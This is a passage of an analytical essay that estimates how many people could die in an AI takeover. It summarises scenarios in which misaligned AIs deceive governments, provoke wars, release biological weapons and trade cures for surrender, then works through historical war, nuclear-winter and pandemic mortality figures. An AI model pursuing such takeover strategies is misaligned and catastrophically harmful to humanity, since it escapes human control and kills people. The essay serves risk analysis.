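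The AI in the race ending considers a coup in late 2027 but decides against it because humans could probably still shut it down. Instead, it makes itself useful by advising politicians and generals and managing the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. It also tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special zones where AIs run the factories, and by the end of 2028 these produce a million new robots a month.

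In this scenario, the two countries never fight the war that opens Clymer's story. In 2029, they agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, though it is supposed to serve both countries. Humans live on a luxurious basic income, most diseases have cures, and hardly anyone would resist if the AI turned on them.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the robot economy fills its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, then spends about three months building around the places where people live. In mid-2030, the AI decides that people are too much of an obstacle and releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors such as submarine crews and people in bunkers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027*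 (2025) that such an attack is far from certain to work.

According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of staying in control. The killing begins two and a half years later, and the story mentions no deaths from the struggle before then. The AI uses a biological weapon, as U3 does, but it kills to clear land for its factories, whereas U3 kills to win. Most of the deaths therefore count as deaths from industrial expansion rather than from the takeover itself.

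Everyone dies in this ending because it assumes that the AI cares almost nothing about what humans want, much as most people care little about insects. With U3's slight moral concern, the same AI could have kept building around people, and the death toll might have been close to zero.

The robots also scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival. Under Greenblatt's definition, victims who would have objected to this would still count as dead.

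### Yudkowsky and Soares: a disease that only the AI can treat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable still needs people when it attacks. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable wants to weaken humanity's control of the world because it can't reach some of the military laboratories that might build a rival AI. But it depends on the power stations and data centres that humans run, so it wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

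The virus Sable releases feels like a mild cold and causes cancer about a month later. Existing drugs are in short supply and don't work on every type of cancer involved. The best hope is a personalised treatment, which a version of Sable can design after analysing the patient's genome for an hour. Soon every graphics processor in the world is running Sable, which doesn't have to fight for this computing power because humanity hands it over willingly. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, also describes this turn to the AI for a cure.

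Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity has died, which would be 820 million people at today's population. AI researchers are overrepresented among the dead because many of them attended a conference while the virus was first spreading. With so many workers gone, nobody resists automation any more. The cancers return a year later, and factories start building humanoid robots to replace the people who die.

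Some of these deaths clearly help Sable, because dead researchers can't build a rival and robots can fill the jobs of dead workers. But a patient can be useful to Sable without dying, because fear of the disease is enough to make people hand over their computers. The death of a retired teacher whose treatment comes too late is probably a side effect, though Sable caused the disease and controls the queue for the cure.

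Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how its own mind functions and quickly makes itself superintelligent. It no longer needs human workers, or even the robots that replaced them. In the scenario, it would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately. If it didn't, they would die when it boiled the oceans to cool its reactors, or when its solar panels destroyed their crops or blocked the sun.

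In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path, so the 10% isn't their estimate of takeover deaths. They could have let Sable become superintelligent almost at once, and the story would then have skipped the plague. They are much more confident about the ending. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", most likely because it uses up the Earth's resources. If they are right, whether the struggle kills a tenth of humanity or nobody hardly affects the final toll, because the AI's expansion kills whoever is left.

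### Putting a price on the scenarios

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published scenarios on a single scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. The 12 include *AI 2027* but not Clymer's story or the Sable story.

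One of the scenarios comes from a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. An AI releases a contagious and lethal virus, and "a significant number of people could die" during the months or years it takes to test and produce a vaccine. To turn this phrase into a number, Stix and colleagues looked to the Black Death, which they say killed between 30% and 60% of people in Europe. They assumed that the AI's virus would kill 25% to 35% of the world's eight billion people, and counted each death as a loss of $50,000, a value they took from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner. This gives

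0.25 × 8 billion × $50,000 = $100 trillion

at the low end and

0.35 × 8 billion × $50,000 = $140 trillion

at the high end. The midpoint is $120 trillion, which corresponds to 2.4 billion deaths.

The arithmetic is right, but the low estimate assumes a smaller share of people die than the lowest Black Death figure cited. The full Black Death range of 30% to 60% would give 2.4 to 4.8 billion deaths and a cost of $120 to $240 trillion. The cost adds no information about the deaths, because it is just the number of deaths multiplied by a fixed dollar value per life.

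The other costs are harder to compare, because they measure different things:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, including *AI 2027* | $543.5 trillion | Average of Posner's figure for extinction and the world's total wealth |
| Pandemic in the paper by Bengio and colleagues | $120 trillion | Deaths, at $50,000 each |
| Another pandemic caused by AI | $14.4 trillion | Economic cost of COVID-19 |
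| Military conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Lost trade, without the cost of the fighting |
| Long blackouts in the US and Europe | $2.26 trillion | Value of the electricity that customers don't receive |

Both pandemics begin when an AI causes the release of biological weapons. One has an estimated cost eight times as high as the other, mainly because Stix and colleagues compared one to the Black Death and the other to COVID-19. The estimates for war and blackouts don't count deaths, so a war that killed a hundred million people could have the same estimated cost as one that killed nobody. At $50,000 per death, the extinction estimate would represent 10.9 billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive. The method used for the first pandemic would put extinction at $400 trillion.

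The playbook's main graph makes the differences look even smaller, because it uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. By its formula, extinction scores 100 and the pandemic that kills 2.4 billion people scores about 95. A scenario in which an AI email assistant makes 1% more American adults anxious scores 66.

Stix and colleagues call economic cost an imperfect proxy, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Their method can separate a theft of a few billion dollars from a global catastrophe, which is roughly its purpose, but it can't show how many people would die in a takeover. Their finding that 28 of the 40 scenarios were too vague to price may be more useful for that question. They also left out disempowerment as too uncertain, so their categories have no obvious place for an ending like Clymer's, in which humanity survives but never regains control.

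### Could the AI manage without people?

The main stories look like this side by side, along with one in which people die without any attack on humanity as a whole:

| Scenario | Main cause of death | When most people die | Share dead at the end | Survivors | Could the AI run an economy without people when the deaths began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Disease and the collapse that follows | During the struggle | 97% | Live in domes | No |
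| *AI 2027*, race ending | Biological weapons | After victory | Everyone | None, only brain scans | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Cancer from a virus, then the AI's expansion | Over several years, with 10% dead after six months | Everyone | None | No, but it could by the end |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintentional omnicide | Starvation | After robots dominate the economy and politics | Nearly everyone | A few at most | Yes |

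In the last of these, robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farming gradually disappears. The machines kill the people who revolt, but most people starve within a few years, though nobody wants them dead. The scenario isn't a takeover in Greenblatt's sense either, because the robots mostly gain power through work and elections.

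The scenarios agree on a lot, such as the use of disease, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. Clymer thanks Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen for conversations that inspired his writing, and Kokotajlo and Larsen both worked on *AI 2027*. The writers were also looking for disasters. Clymer, for example, deliberately drew on the most devastating futures he finds plausible. A takeover that killed hardly anyone wouldn't have served their purpose, so an average of the scenarios' death tolls would be meaningless.

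Whether the AI can manage without people affects when people die and who survives. U3 and Sable still need people when they attack, so each keeps some alive. U3 vaccinates its recruits, and Sable controls who gets treatment. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until robots can do the work, as in Shulman's late takeover. Waiting prevents most takeover deaths in that story, but humanity still goes extinct.

U3 and Sable don't wait because they have AI rivals. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* have a similar problem, but they make a deal with each other that gives them time to build the robots.

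## How many people could a war started or fought by AI kill?

Clymer doesn't say how many people die in the war between the United States and China in his story, and Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of such a war only from lost trade. Records of past wars and models of nuclear war can help estimate the deaths, though how well they apply depends on who is fighting.

An AI might get two human states to fight each other, as U3 does. Humans would then choose the targets and use weapons that already exist, so earlier wars between great powers are a fair guide to the death toll. The AI would gain from the loss of ships, missiles and trained soldiers. It would gain much less from civilian deaths, but would have no reason to end the war to prevent them.

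An AI might also arm human allies against everyone else, as Shulman imagined. The closest precedents are civil wars in which an outside power backs one faction. The allies would have cities and families to lose, so fear of retaliation might restrain them even if it didn't restrain the AI.

Rival AIs might fight over data centres, power stations and factories in areas where people live. Such a war would have no close precedent. Human conquerors have usually wanted at least some residents alive as workers, taxpayers or recruits, but an AI with enough robots would need none of these.

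### Deaths in conventional war

The First World War killed about 15 to 22 million people, or roughly 1% of a world population of about 1.8 billion. The same share of today's population would be 70 to 100 million. These figures leave out most deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which troop movements helped to spread and which probably killed more people than the fighting did.

The Second World War killed 3 to 3.7% of humanity, but death rates varied widely by country. Poland lost around 17% of its people, the Soviet Union around 14%, and the United States about 0.3%. Roughly half of Poland's dead were Jews whom Nazi Germany set out to exterminate, so the Polish rate reflects genocide as well as war. If the whole world lost people at the Soviet rate today, about 1.1 billion would die. The war's worldwide rate was far lower, partly because most of Latin America and much of Africa saw little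 or no fighting. An AI at war with every government at once might bring fighting to more of the world.

Conventional weapons can kill a similar share of people much faster in a small area. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 households in Gaza, in which interviewers asked what had happened to the 9,729 people who lived in them on the eve of the war. It estimates that 75,200 people, or 3.4% of the population, had died violently by early January 2025, after 15 months of war (95% confidence interval 63,600 to 86,800). The official count for the same period was about 49,000.

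If people worldwide died violently at Gaza's annual rate, about 270 million would die each year. But Gaza had only 2.2 million people, crowded into a territory that few could leave. Matching that rate everywhere would take about 3,700 wars of the same size at once, and no country has the munitions for that. An AI with a huge automated arms industry might eventually make enough, but by then it could probably win without using most of them.

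### Why the ratio of indirect to direct deaths varies so much

Many forecasters of war deaths estimate how many people weapons would kill, then multiply that number to allow for indirect deaths. The usual multiplier comes from a 2008 report by the Geneva Declaration Secretariat that compares 13 conflicts. In most of the conflicts with good data, between 3 and 15 people died indirectly for each person who died by violence. The report suggests a ratio of four to one as a conservative figure.

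Researchers rarely observe indirect deaths one by one. The standard method, which Spagat and van Weezel (2018) call "surprisingly indirect", is to estimate excess deaths from all causes, subtract the violent deaths and treat the rest as indirect.

Take an invented region of one million people where 50 people a day died before a war and 60 a day die during it. That makes 10 excess deaths a day, or 3,650 a year. If violence killed 650 of them, the other 3,000 were indirect, and the ratio is

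3,000 ÷ 650 ≈ 4.6.

If the peacetime figure were really 55 a day, the excess would fall to 1,825 a year, the indirect deaths to 1,175, and the ratio to 1.8. A 10% error in the baseline would therefore cut the ratio by more than half.

Errors of this size are easy to make, because many countries had poor records before war began. Afghanistan last attempted a census in 1979, and the Soviet invasion disrupted it. *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries*, a 2025 review of research on the Middle East and nearby countries, found that only 3 of the 43 studies that covered indirect deaths reported them separately. The others combined them with violent deaths, normal deaths or both.

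The Small Arms Survey report's highest ratio of indirect to violent deaths, 15.7 for Sierra Leone, depends on a guess about population growth. Researchers projected how many people the country would have had in 2002 without its civil war and compared this with the actual number. They counted the shortfall of about 460,000 people as deaths and attributed about 27,000 of them to violence. The projection assumed that the population would have grown 1.96% a year. With growth of 1.4%, which the report describes as unrealistically low, violence accounts for about a quarter of the deaths and the ratio drops to around three.

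The Costs of War project also used the four-to-one ratio to estimate that 4.5 to 4.7 million people died in the post-9/11 wars. Its 2023 report, *How Death Outlives War* by the anthropologist Stephanie Savell, multiplied 905,000 to 940,000 direct deaths by four to estimate indirect deaths, then added the two. The report therefore assumed, rather than measured, that four in five deaths were indirect. Savell says that no single ratio fits all wars, and that a lower one may be right for Iraq and a higher one for Afghanistan and Yemen. With a ratio of 0.5 instead of 4, the total would be about 1.4 million.

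Estimates can differ a lot even for the same war:

| War | Indirect deaths per direct death | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 | Small Arms Survey |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1998–2002 | 9 | Small Arms Survey |
| Iraq, 2003–07 | 3 | Small Arms Survey |
| Iraq, 2003–11 | 0.5 | Savell |
| Yemen, to 2021 | 1.5 | Savell |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.5 | Spagat and colleagues |
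| Gaza, to January 2025 | 0.1 | Spagat and colleagues |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 | Spagat and colleagues |

Savell, and Spagat and colleagues, took their figures for Iraq, Yemen and Kosovo from other researchers. For Gaza, Spagat and colleagues ran their own survey and found 8,540 more non-violent deaths than expected. A four-to-one ratio would have meant about 300,000. They conclude that a high ratio "is not inevitable". Their interviewers couldn't enter the north of Gaza or Rafah, where access to aid was worse, so the survey may have missed some of these deaths. They also think the ratio has probably risen since, because conditions got worse and monitors declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025.

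Some of the variation is real, and the Small Arms Survey report attributes it to how healthy people were and how good their medical care was before the war, how quickly aid arrived, and how long and intense the fighting was. Kosovo had decent clinics, a short war and a fast relief effort. In Congo, people were already poor, the war was long, and aid reached few of them.

In a war involving AI, these causes could raise or lower the ratio. Rich countries would start with healthy people and good hospitals, which suggests a low ratio. But aid comes from places at peace, and a world war might leave few of those. Rich countries also depend heavily on electricity and long supply chains, and the wars in the table give little evidence about the effects of losing them.

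The ratio is also unreliable for an AI that fights differently from a human army. If an AI killed 10,000 soldiers and cut off supplies to a country of 50 million people, the four-to-one ratio would give 40,000 indirect deaths, but the real number would depend on how long the supplies stayed off and could be in the millions. Applying the ratio to a forecast based on the share of people who died in the World Wars would count some deaths twice, because those totals already include many of the deaths from hunger and disease.

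### Nuclear war, from blast to famine

A nuclear explosion kills first through heat and pressure. The flash burns people and starts fires kilometres away, and the shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends smoke high into the atmosphere.

An explosion at or near the ground also sweeps up soil and debris, which become radioactive and come down as fallout, mostly within a day. The radiation fades quickly. By a common rule of thumb, it drops to a tenth of its strength each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. Many people could survive by staying indoors for those two days, if they had water and knew to do it.

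The smoke can kill people far from the war. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, causing a nuclear winter in which the ground cools, rainfall drops, and crops fail.

In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers followed these steps for six amounts of soot. They used wars between India and Pakistan for the five smaller amounts, and for the largest a war in which 4,400 warheads hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. The table gives their estimates of how many people would die in the attacks and how many would have no food by the end of the second year:

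| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two | Share of the 6.7 billion people in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

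The widely repeated warning that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people comes from the last row. Farmland would cool by an average of almost 15 °C at the worst point, about three times the difference between today's global temperature and that of the last ice age. Harvests would fall by around 90% within four years. Fishing couldn't make up the loss, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

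Adding the two columns of deaths together would count some people twice, because the modellers didn't subtract those killed in the attacks from the number who would need food. They also used the 2010 population and didn't count deaths from fallout.

#### What the famine figures assume

The modellers assumed that all international trade in food stops, that people eat stored food in the first year, and that in the second year they eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. They also assumed that each country then gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else.

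Stopping trade matters most when there is little soot. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world would have about 13% more food calories than in 2010, because people eating animal feed would more than make up for the lost harvest. The United States would have 71% more. The 255 million people in the first row would starve because food couldn't cross borders, even though the world had enough.

Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, where the table shows 2.5 billion people without food, the modellers calculated that there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world. With 150 million tonnes, no amount of sharing would be enough. Eating all the food that households now waste would then save about 260 million people but leave 5.1 billion without food.

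The model also leaves out most of what farmers might do to adapt, such as planting hardier crops or building greenhouses. *How catastrophes impact access to food*, from the research organisation ALLFED (Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters), argues for preparing "resilient foods" that could feed people after such a disaster. The 2022 model doesn't include large-scale production of foods that need little sunlight. But it also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damaged roads and ports, and stronger ultraviolet light, all of which would make the famine worse.

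The optimistic assumptions look weaker in a takeover. Countries would have to trade, share and build new food industries within about a year while an AI was fighting or deceiving them. An AI that wanted people to survive could help a great deal by organising the effort, but one still trying to win might offer food only in return for surrender.

#### How much soot would there be?

The amount of soot is probably the most disputed part of the calculation. In simplified form, it is

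warheads × area burned by each × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that reaches the stratosphere.

Because these numbers multiply, modest errors add up quickly. If three of them were each 30% too high, the true amount in the largest scenario would be

150 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 51 million tonnes.

The table suggests that this would leave around 2.5 billion people without food instead of 5.3 billion. If the three figures were 30% too low, there would be about 330 million tonnes.

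*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at almost every step. Researchers know little about how much material could burn in modern cities, which differ in materials and fire safety from the cities that burned in the Second World War. Collapsed buildings may burn differently from standing ones. Existing models often can't predict how high the smoke from an intense city fire would rise, and the review describes the amount of smoke that rain would wash out as "a major unknown".

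The committee also questioned the assumption in some earlier studies that countries would fire every warhead they had. It thought about half was more likely, and proposed that researchers model future wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce 68 million tonnes under the 2022 team's assumptions, which is still more than in any of the India–Pakistan wars.

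The National Academies wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That doesn't mean they found nuclear winter implausible. Their committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll, and left out fallout because it wasn't part of the task. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided.

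The estimate of five billion deaths is better read as the result of one severe scenario than as a forecast for any war between the United States and Russia. The direct toll of 360 million doesn't depend on soot, and it is more than the number of people who would die if a war killed the same share of today's population as the Second World War did.

### What changes if an AI directs the war?

More accurate weapons could save many civilians. In 1941, a British review of night bombing found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Air forces that couldn't hit factories burned down the cities around them instead. An AI with accurate weapons and good information about its targets wouldn't have that reason to destroy a city. It could attack a few thousand military sites and leave most people alone, if destroying those sites were enough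 to take over.

Accurate weapons still kill people near the target. Spagat and colleagues estimated that women, children and people over 64 made up 56% of violent deaths in Gaza, where the Israeli military had guided weapons and extensive surveillance. The number of civilians killed depends a lot on how many deaths an attacker will accept for each target. Human armies answer to laws, voters and allies, although these often fail to restrain them. An AI might answer to none of these, and might accept a thousand deaths to destroy one radio transmitter.

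Indifference to losses could also make a war longer. Russia left the First World War after a revolution at home, and Germany asked for an armistice as its army was collapsing and its people were going hungry. An AI's machines wouldn't mutiny or go hungry, so it could keep fighting as long as it could replace them. The Second World War killed about half a percent of humanity a year, and another six years at that rate would have doubled its toll. But an AI strong enough to win in a week might kill fewer people than a human army that took years, especially if it left food and water supplies working.

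The AI's own needs matter most for nuclear war. Nuclear explosions would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres, and kill the technicians who run them. An AI that still relied on these would have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war. It would also have a reason not to start a conventional war between nuclear powers, because it might not be able to stop them from escalating. U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, hopes for a full nuclear war anyway, which makes sense only if its hidden bases could survive and rebuild.

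Unlike the explosions, the famine caused by nuclear winter would kill people over a year or two while leaving most machines intact. An AI that needed human workers would lose most of them, but one that could run its own economy would mainly lose solar power, and could switch to nuclear reactors or gas. Such an AI would have less reason to avoid nuclear winter, though it would also have less to gain from one, because deaths in the second year would come too late to help it win quickly.

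If an AI used nuclear weapons, its choice of targets could change the death toll by billions. Strikes on missile silos, which are mostly in open country, would produce much less soot than strikes on cities, which hold the fuel for firestorms. But they would produce more local fallout, because weapons meant for buried targets explode at ground level. An AI trying only to destroy an enemy's missiles might cause a disaster for the regions downwind without causing a global famine, although the governments it attacked could still fire their surviving missiles at cities.

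Two AIs fighting each other would both want to capture power stations and factories in working order, which would give the people living nearby some protection. That protection could end if one side was about to lose and chose to wreck what it couldn't keep. In 1938, the Chinese government broke the Yellow River's dykes to slow the advancing Japanese army. It had no wish to kill its own civilians, but the flood and the famine that followed killed several hundred thousand of them.

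## How many could die of disease used to disable resistance?

An epidemic, unlike a nuclear war, leaves power stations and data centres standing. Shulman pointed out that starting one also takes little heavy equipment. People might at first think the outbreak was natural, so their side could be badly weakened before they knew they had an enemy. An attacker can also offer to cure the sick, which would be faster than rebuilding a bombed city.

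The main drawback of disease is that it is hard to control. Epidemics take weeks or months to spread and may miss soldiers in sealed bunkers. They can also infect the AI's own allies and technicians. A cure that only the AI can supply would reduce that risk and give everyone else a reason to surrender.

### Surrender in return for a cure

In his interview with Patel, Shulman described an AI that develops a treatment for a disease before releasing the disease. Only those who surrender live, and he thought many people might surrender themselves or their countries because they could see this happening. Patel imagined the AI first releasing something that turns everybody blue, just to show what it can do. If governments gave in at that point, the threat might work without killing anyone.

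If they didn't, the toll would depend heavily on how long they waited. Take an invented epidemic that kills 10,000 people in a country in its first week, with weekly deaths doubling after that. Suppose the cure takes two weeks to stop the deaths once the government surrenders. A government that surrenders after four weeks suffers six weeks of deaths:

10,000 × (2⁶ − 1) = 630,000.

A government that holds out for eight weeks suffers ten:

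10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2 million.

By waiting twice as long, it loses sixteen times as many people. Deaths can't keep doubling for long, because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, but governments would have to decide while it was still growing.

Governments would have good reasons to hesitate before surrendering, since they would need to establish that an AI was responsible, that its cure worked, and that it would keep supplying the cure after they had disarmed. If the first country to surrender saw its people recover, that might settle some of these doubts, unless other countries attacked it, as happens to Russia in Clymer's story. Shulman suggested that an AI with enough stolen information could also threaten leaders individually. That might speed up a surrender, since even a president who would accept millions of deaths might give in to save their own life. But if the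 disease killed the president and most of the cabinet, there might be nobody left with the authority to surrender.

The AI would also have to distribute the cure it promised. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, more than 40% of people hadn't received a dose, even though the world's factories and airlines were working. If the cure in the example took four weeks to stop the deaths instead of two, about four times as many people would die. So millions could die after their government surrendered, even if the AI kept its word.

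### How deadly were past pandemics?

The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, is a common benchmark for the worst that disease can do. Stix and colleagues used it to estimate the cost of a virus released by AI. Recent histories often say it killed about half of all Europeans, or 50 million people, within about five years. Nineteenth-century historians put the toll at a quarter or more. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) write in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* that the higher figure rests on a few regions with good records, such as parts of England, France and Italy, which historians treated as typical of the rest. Many of those records describe crowded towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside.

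Izdebski and colleagues looked for independent evidence in old pollen. When farm workers die, fields go untended, and less cereal pollen settles in nearby lakes and bogs. The team compared pollen from the century before the plague and the century after it, at 261 sites in 21 regions. In central Italy, forest grew back over abandoned land, which suggests a very high toll, while in Poland farming kept expanding. Pollen can't provide a death count, but these differences make it hard to believe that half the population died everywhere. If half of Europeans lived in places that lost 50% of their people, and the other half in places that lost 10%, the overall toll would be 30%.

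Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic have risen and fallen. A 1920s calculation gave 21.5 million, and a 1991 paper raised this to between 24.7 and 39.3 million. *Updating the accounts* (2002) proposed about 50 million and warned that the real toll could be twice as high. *Reassessing the global mortality burden of the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) used death records from 13 countries and British India, and allowed for the war and existing trends in mortality. It estimated 17.4 million deaths and described anything above 25 million as unrealistic.

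Poor records explain much of the disagreement over how many people died in the 1918–19 influenza pandemic. In Japan, death registrations suggest that it killed less than 0.9% of the population. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts instead and estimated a loss of about 3.7%.

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported deaths from the disease. The difference includes deaths from unrecorded infections and deaths that occurred because the pandemic disrupted medical care. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* also estimates excess deaths, for 191 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021, but national reports of deaths from all causes were available for only 74 of them.

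| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of the population | Same share of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe only | 25 to 50 million | 25–50% | 2.1 to 4.1 billion |
| 1918 influenza, low estimate | 17.4 million | 1.0% | 79 million |
| 1918 influenza, common estimate | 50 million | 2.8% | 230 million |
| 1918 influenza, high estimate | 100 million | 5.6% | 460 million |
| COVID-19, excess deaths | 22.1 million | 0.3% | 23 million |

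The number of people who fall ill matters too, because a soldier with a high fever can't fight. The 1918 influenza made about a third of the world's population ill, according to *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018). That was around 600 million people, or between 6 and 34 for every death, depending on which estimate of the death toll is right. An AI that only needed to disable an army for two weeks might use a disease that killed few of the soldiers, but it would need a much deadlier one to threaten to kill everyone who refused to surrender.

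### Smallpox and the conquest of Mexico

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in April or May 1520, with a fleet that the governor of Cuba had sent to replace the conquistador Hernán Cortés. At the end of June, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and nearly destroyed his army. Cuitláhuac, who had led them, became ruler soon afterwards. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed him after 80 days in power.

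McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reconstructed how smallpox helped the Spaniards. New Aztec rulers usually secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, but Cuitláhuac's young successor had no time for that, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. A Spanish friar who later wrote a history of the conquest recorded that the epidemic also killed many Aztec leaders and veteran soldiers. It killed some of Cortés' allies too, but he benefited because several peoples asked him to choose their new rulers.

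Nobody planned the epidemic, and Cortés had no cure to offer. But most of his Spanish soldiers were immune, which gave them much the same advantage that an AI's vaccinated recruits would have. The disease alone wasn't enough to conquer Mexico, since Cortés also depended on his local allies.

Historians still disagree about how many people died. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the toll of this first epidemic at 5 to 8 million. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives the same range and describes it as a fifth to a third of a population of 25 million. If the population was only 10 million, the same shares would mean 2 to 3.3 million deaths.

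The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the epidemic was "a mild attack of smallpox" with little lasting effect. McCaa had some sympathy for this view at first, but changed his mind after checking Brooks' five main sources against many others in Spanish and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He agreed that the estimate that half the people had died was too high, but he was confident that the disease had hit Mexico several times harder than Europe. He didn't think the evidence was good enough to tell whether a fifth, a quarter or a third of the people had died.

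The population kept falling for the rest of the century, and smallpox was only part of the reason. Acuna-Soto and colleagues attribute another 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, which may have been native fevers made worse by drought. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi‐Bacci, 2006) notes that people at the time also blamed forced labour, upheaval and war. A new pathogen could do similar damage to any population today if most of the deaths were due to a lack of immunity, but if overwork and hunger caused most of them, the death toll after a takeover would depend more on how the AI treated the people it had defeated.

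### When workers fall ill or stay at home

An epidemic also kills some people who never catch the disease, because a nurse, lorry driver or power-station engineer they depended on was ill, looking after a relative or too frightened to come to work. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* recounts that absences closed schools and businesses in 1918.

Illness alone might not keep a large share of workers away at once. If a third of them fell ill over twelve weeks and each missed two weeks, the average share off sick would be

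1/3 × 2/12 ≈ 5.6%.

Absences would be higher at the peak, and fear could increase them further. In 2006, US government planners assumed that up to 40% of staff might be away during the worst weeks of a severe pandemic, including people caring for others or afraid of infection.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff absences could bring down a power grid. Short-handed repair crews fall behind after storms, and small blackouts become common. Then supply and demand become so unbalanced that power stations shut down automatically, and there aren't enough staff to restart them. Without electricity, the phone network, water system and fuel supply fail, so spare parts for the grid can't be delivered.

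This hypothetical scenario doesn't specify how many workers would have to be missing. Soldiers could fill some of the empty posts, and small teams can be isolated from everyone else. In spring 2020, the operator of New York's grid housed some of its control-room staff at work. But Denkenberger and colleagues point out that abandoning crowded workplaces could be rational if a disease were deadly enough. An AI that still needed the grid would have to keep power workers from leaving, perhaps by treating them first.

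#### A worked example

Suppose a pandemic makes a third of the world's 8.2 billion people ill, the same share as in 1918, and that 5% of patients die even with good hospital care. The deaths that no hospital could have prevented are

8.2 billion × 1/3 × 5% ≈ 137 million.

Suppose another 5% of patients would survive only with hospital care, and there are enough beds and staff for one in five of them. The remaining four-fifths, or 4% of all patients, die:

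8.2 billion × 1/3 × 4% ≈ 109 million.

People would also keep having heart attacks, difficult births and other emergencies. About 61 million people die in a normal year, according to WHO. If the loss of medical care raised that number by half for a year, about 30 million more people would die.

The total is about 276 million, or 3.4% of humanity, which is similar to the share killed in the Second World War. Half of these people die because they can't get medical care. The assumption about other emergencies is pessimistic, since deaths from all causes were only 17.9% higher than expected in 2021, the worst year of COVID-19. But the example also assumes that supplies of electricity, water and food continue, which they might not.

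The same arithmetic limits how many people an infection can kill directly. To kill half of humanity, it would have to infect everyone and kill half of them, or infect two-thirds and kill three-quarters of those. Clymer reaches the 97% toll in his story only by adding crop diseases, war and the collapse of society. Isolated communities would be hard to infect, a problem RAND considered in its study of extinction.

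### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

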